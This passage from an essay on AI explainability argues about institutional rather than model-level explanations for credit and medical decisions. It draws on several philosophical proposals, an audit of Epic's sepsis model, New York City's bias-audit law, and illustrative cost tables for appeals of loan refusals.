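This history partly confirms Vredenburgh's claim about cost. For about fifty years, American lenders have given legally required reasons for refusing credit and have kept lending, and the duty applies whatever technology they use. But most of that experience is with scorecards and loan officers, and the reasons are only a few words each, so it can't show that the richer explanations she wants would also be affordable.

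Part of the burden may also be hidden. If a bank keeps a scorecard because it would struggle to explain a neural network, it spends almost nothing on explanations, but some applicants may be denied loans that a better model would have approved. It is therefore hard to tell from the outside whether lenders find complex models easy to explain or simply avoid them. The accuracy comparisons suggest that the hidden loss is small if the alternative is boosted trees, and larger if it's one of the newest networks.

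Checking the explanations also costs money, and the amount hardly depends on how many people a lender refuses. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year to validate the reasons that a network's software produces. A bank with 20,000 refusals a year would spend $15 on each, while a credit union with 500 would spend $600 and would probably do better to use a model it can read. A lender can skip the validation fairly safely if nobody compares its notices with its model, so low spending may reflect weak enforcement as much as an easy task.

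A legal duty to explain therefore proves that people demand explanations and that institutions supply them, but not that the explanations are faithful to the model. A regulator could test this by taking 500 refusals from a lender, changing the factors listed in each notice to the level of applicants who just passed, and running the model again. It would then do the same with an equal number of factors that the notice left out. If the second set of changes raised scores about as much as the first, the lender's reasons would be no better than a random selection. Even a lender that did well on this test might be giving reasons that nobody could use, and the regulator would have to ask applicants whether they could use them.

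## Explaining the institution instead of the model

When an American bank refuses an applicant, it sends her a notice listing the factors that counted against her. The notice doesn't cover why the bank relies on a model that uses those factors, or whether anyone has tested the model on people like her. The answers depend on choices made by people at the bank, who can explain them however complicated the model is. Several philosophers and lawyers think explaining these choices matters most. If they are right, institutions could provide much of what an explanation requirement should demand without anyone understanding the model.

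### What a doctor needs to know about a program

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that a doctor deciding whether to rely on a program needs reasons to trust it in her own hospital. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs a consent form before an operation trusts the surgeon because she already trusts the surgeon's training, the licensing boards and the colleagues who would notice bad work, not because of the form. Similarly, a heat map or an accuracy score helps a doctor only if she already has grounds to trust the people who produced it.

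An institutional explanation is supposed to supply those grounds. It tells her what the designers were trying to achieve, which doctors they worked with, which patients the data came from, and how the hospital will keep checking the program.

A friend of one of the two philosophers had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a program predicted that another round would make her cancer much less likely to return. The staff pressed her to have it, but they couldn't tell her how the program was trained, which cancers it predicted best, or when it was last evaluated. She had to weigh the prediction against the misery of more chemotherapy, and a list of the program's most important inputs wouldn't have told her how much to trust the prediction.

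Theunissen and Browning also reinterpret the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. They say that the doctors needed to know what care the predictions assumed, which a feature attribution naming asthma wouldn't have shown. They are right about the attribution but underrate readable models. The original researchers discovered the pattern because they had also trained a set of readable rules on the same records, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk.

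Institutional explanations also go out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors had little else to go on. Eight months later, the virus, patients and treatments had changed but the program had not, so the original reasons for trusting it no longer held. They conclude that an institutional explanation has to include when someone will next audit the program.

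### Publishing the goal, the measure and the results

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want institutions to explain themselves to the public as well as to users. They think counterfactual explanations take too much for granted. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt learns nothing about why the bank judges people by their debts. They define design publicity as giving people what they need to judge whether a decision is justified, and it has four parts:

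- Value transparency means stating the goal of the system and any moral limits on how it pursues that goal.
- Translation transparency means stating how the designers turned the goal into something a computer can measure.
- Performance transparency means stating how well the system meets the goal, and how and on what data somebody tested this.
- Consistency transparency means proving that the institution applies the same rule to everyone. Cryptographic methods can prove this without revealing the rule.

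Their example is a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep terrorists out without disrupting matches too much. Suppose the vendor translates this goal into making as few mistakes as possible, and counts letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Anyone who reads this can see the problem: if one person in a crowd of 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that lets everybody in is 99.998% accurate. A security expert can object to the vendor's target without knowing how the network recognises a face.

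Nobody can predict repayment perfectly, so every lender refuses some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that all of a bank's decisions are justified, including the mistaken ones, if its goal is legitimate, its model meets that goal well enough and it applies the model consistently. They take this from Rawls, who held that if officials run just institutions impartially, the outcomes are just. An applicant therefore can't demand an exception merely because the model is wrong about her, just as the head physician's son can't demand one when a hospital allots scarce treatment by lottery.

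This is more convincing for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. If the bank refuses a woman because it never checked how its model treats seasonal workers, she has a complaint, even if the model treats all seasonal workers the same way. Loi and colleagues could answer that the bank's use of the model was never justified, but somebody has to break down the results by type of income to find that out. Retraining is also a problem, because a bank that updates its model every month may treat identical applications differently in March and April. Loi and colleagues would have the bank announce each change and show that the new version is considerably better.

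### Justification to someone who can impose a penalty

Publishing all this achieves little if nobody can act on it. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, start from accountability, which they define as having to justify your conduct to someone who can penalise you if the justification is inadequate. A king who rules more gently because he fears a revolt still isn't accountable, since he has no obligation to give his subjects reasons.

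They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed and asks why she crashed. A report by her bed describes the forces on the wheel and the molecular structure of the plastic in the car door. This may all be true, but she wants to know why the wheel came off a month after the manufacturer serviced her car. They think technical explanations of a model often miss the point in the same way, which benefits powerful companies. If Facebook let users change their recorded sex or location and watch their feeds change, many would feel that it had explained itself, even though they still wouldn't know why it chose to rank posts by engagement.

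Gillis and Simons would have institutions justify their choices mainly to regulators, because people often struggle with even simple disclosures and some discrimination shows up only in aggregate. Asking about design choices can also lead to simpler models. They mention a project where setting a performance target of 75% in advance allowed the developers to cut the number of inputs from 18,000 to 200, then to 20 and finally to eight.

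The weakness of this approach is that the applicant depends on how active the regulator is. The CFPB has cut back its enforcement, so a bank that owed its justification only to that agency would now have less to fear.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

A bank might regard all of this as good practice but deny that it owes this to anyone. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern others do owe explanations, primarily to the political community rather than to the person a decision affects. He argues that people can't authorise a use of power they can't check. Suppose a town chooses 100 litter wardens at random, tells only the wardens, and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, neither you nor any bystander can confirm that she is a warden. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any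 authority.

Lazar thinks the explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether officials are using their power properly. It should cover which rules and evidence the officials used, whether they treat like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the outcome, and who authorised the officials. It doesn't have to cover how a network computes its outputs. If publishing the explanation would help people cheat, officials can give it to elected representatives in private. But Lazar's view isn't purely institutional, because somebody has to test the model to find out whether trivial changes in the data would reverse its outputs. He would also like developers, where possible, to build models that show how much each input contributed.

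Lazar denies that a justification alone is enough. An agency can show that a decision was permissible without showing how it reached the decision, and people may need an explanation most when the decision was unjustified. Gillis and Simons could agree, since by "justification" they mean an account of the choices an institution actually made.

His argument applies better to a welfare office than to a bank. He defines governing as setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and he thinks social media companies govern when they police what people say. A lender with many competitors hardly governs its applicants, though a credit bureau whose scores every lender uses comes closer to governing them.

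In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure based a stricter requirement on public reason, the demand that power be justified to citizens. According to Michael Da Silva's *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Maclure holds that opaque AI can't meet this standard, so only systems above some threshold of explainability should be available. Da Silva replies that in medicine, if public reason requires people to know how a program works, it faces the same problems as other demands for explainable AI, such as the lack of any agreed standard for how much they must know. If it only requires reasons for allowing the program into hospitals, a regulator can provide them by testing the program rigorously, even if the program is opaque.

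The second option amounts to an institutional explanation, and it seems enough for the lower-risk medical tools that Da Silva mainly has in mind. It works less well where nobody can test the tool well. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will know whether the prediction was right.

### What the bank would have to disclose

Gillis and Simons list the questions a regulator should ask, and require reasons for every answer. Their questions and the other proposals suggest roughly the following account of the bank's loan model, with invented details:

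| Item | What the bank might state |
|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | The bank wants to make profitable loans. Its credit committee approved the model, and a named director answers for it. |
| Outcome predicted | "Default" means a payment 90 days late within two years. A longer period would have meant using older loans. |
| Training records | 200,000 loans made between 2019 and 2023. They include nobody whom the bank refused. |
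| Inputs | 180 items from the application and credit file. The bank left out postcodes because they can stand in for race. |
| Cutoff | The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 11%. |
| Alternatives | On 10,000 past applications, the best readable model made 1,600 mistakes and the network made 1,500. |
| Results | Error rates on last year's applicants, by sex, ethnic group, age and type of income. |
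| Role of staff | Officers may overrule the model and did so in 4% of cases, for reasons they recorded. |
| Changes | The bank last retrained the model in June. An outside auditor will test it again in January. |
| Complaints | How to appeal, how many people did so last year, and how many succeeded. |

The cutoff shows how much one line can reveal. If a default costs the bank $8,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,000, lending to someone with a default risk of *p* is profitable only if

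8,000p < 1,000(1 − p)

So *p* must be below one in nine, or about 11%. If the model's estimates are accurate, about eight in nine of the people the bank refuses just above the cutoff would have repaid. An applicant could learn more about her refusal from this than from a list of inputs, and she could also dispute it. If the bank had to count a $2,000 loss to each creditworthy person it refused, the right-hand side would become 3,000(1 − p) and the cutoff would rise to about 27%.

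A well-run bank already has most of this information, so writing it down should cost little. Measuring the results costs more, because the bank has to make some test loans to count wrongful refusals. The bank may also object to publishing its cutoff and margins, but it could give the full version to a regulator and a summary to everyone else.

### Giving the network a smaller role

Buijsman thinks that information of this kind helps people object to a system but not to a single decision made with it. He proposes changing what the network does, so that a person makes the decision that matters and can explain it without mentioning the network. He describes three systems that work like this:

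- A program for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctors then explain their conclusion by citing the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one program examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. A woman went for further tests if either of them suspected cancer.
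- A health insurer automatically pays claims that its program scores highly. Employees assess the rest without any advice from the program.

A bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve the applications it scored as safe, and loan officers would decide the others themselves, so everyone the bank refused could question the person responsible. If the network approved 30,000 of 50,000 applications a year and an officer spent an hour on each of the rest, at $60 an hour, the officers' reviews would cost $1.2 million a year, or $40 for each automatic approval.

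But the network would still influence who gets a loan. Suppose two applicants have each missed two payments. The network approves the first, and an officer refuses the second because of the missed payments. The officer's reason is sincere, but it doesn't explain why the first applicant got a loan, and nobody can explain that without referring to the network. An officer who knows that the safe applications never reach her may also be suspicious of the ones that do. The bank could partly address both problems by sending her a random sample of applications the network would have approved and checking how many she refuses.

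### Sepsis alarms at a Michigan hospital

By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had another Epic program, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis. Epic had reported that the program would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it between 76% and 83% of the time. Andrew Wong and co-authors checked this on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the program flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

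The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients, as a reliabilist would recommend, and didn't need to look inside the model. The result also supports Theunissen and Browning. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team also used clinical criteria, which may account for part of the gap. A doctor who knew how Epic had defined sepsis, and that nobody had tested the program on her own patients, would have had good reason to doubt the published figures.

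A list of inputs would have helped too. The health news site STAT reported that one input was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An alarm that uses this input will sometimes alert a doctor to a problem she already suspects.

Wong and his co-authors worked at a large research hospital that could do this kind of study. A small rural hospital would have to pay for one or repeat the original mistake of trusting figures from elsewhere.

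### New York's bias audits

New York City requires some employers to publish part of an institutional explanation. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job candidates have had to have a recent independent audit, post a summary of it online, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and employers don't have to say what the tool is for or why it measures candidates as it does.

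Soon after enforcement began, Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no tool.

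The New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, which failed to direct three-quarters of them to the right place.

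This is weak evidence about whether institutional explanations help anyone, since the students found so few of them. It is stronger evidence that a law shouldn't let institutions decide whether they owe an explanation, or rely on complaints from candidates who may not know that an employer used a tool.

### The applicant whose own case went wrong

The main objection to institutional explanations is that a person can have a true and complete one and still not know whether the institution handled her case correctly. This is a good reason to share some of Karlan and Kugelberg's doubts about a right to system-level explanations. Suppose the bank publishes everything in the table, but refuses an applicant after a clerk puts another customer's missed payments in her file. The published error rates may count her refusal as a mistake, but she can't learn that from them. The bank didn't apply its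 rule to her own data, so even Loi and colleagues' argument wouldn't justify the refusal, but she has no way of knowing about the clerk's mistake.

The usual answer is to let her appeal. How well this works depends on what she knows about her case. Suppose the bank refuses 20,000 people a year, 400 of them because of a factual mistake, and an appeal takes two hours of an officer's time, at $60 an hour. If applicants know nothing about their cases, perhaps 5% will appeal, whether or not there was a mistake. If the bank tells them the main factors, perhaps half of those with a mistake in their file will recognise it and appeal, along with 5% of the others. The bank could instead have someone spend 20 minutes checking every refused file, and catch perhaps three-quarters of the mistakes.

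| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Mistakes found | Cost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by people who know nothing about their own case | $120,000 | 20 | $6,000 |
| Appeals by people who know the main factors | $141,600 | 200 | $708 |
| A short check of every refused file | $400,000 | 300 | $1,333 |

These figures assume that every appeal finds the mistake if there is one. The second row depends heavily on the guess that half would recognise a mistake, which nobody has measured. But unless that guess is far too high, a short individual explanation makes appeals far more effective for very little money, so replacing it with an institutional one would be a false economy.

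Some people would also need help appealing. If an advocate of the kind Vredenburgh proposes cost $100,000 a year and could handle 500 cases, helping all 1,180 people who appeal under the second arrangement would add about $236,000.

Mistakes of judgement are harder to correct. The network might wrongly treat seasonal income as unstable even if every fact in the file is right. An officer can reconsider the application from scratch without understanding the network, but if she is usually less accurate than the network, she may do more harm than good. To judge whether the network went wrong in this case, she needs to know how it treated the income, and an institutional explanation won't include that.

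She also needs the authority and the information to disagree. After an algorithm helped Dutch officials wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, some parents tried to challenge it. Officials told them they couldn't see what data the algorithm had used, and reportedly defended decisions by saying the algorithm had made them.

Appeals can be compatible with the consistency that Loi and colleagues value if everyone can appeal on the same terms. But a bank that relies on appeals should give each refused applicant the main factors in its decision and a copy of the data it used about her. If it doesn't, it should pay someone to check every refusal.
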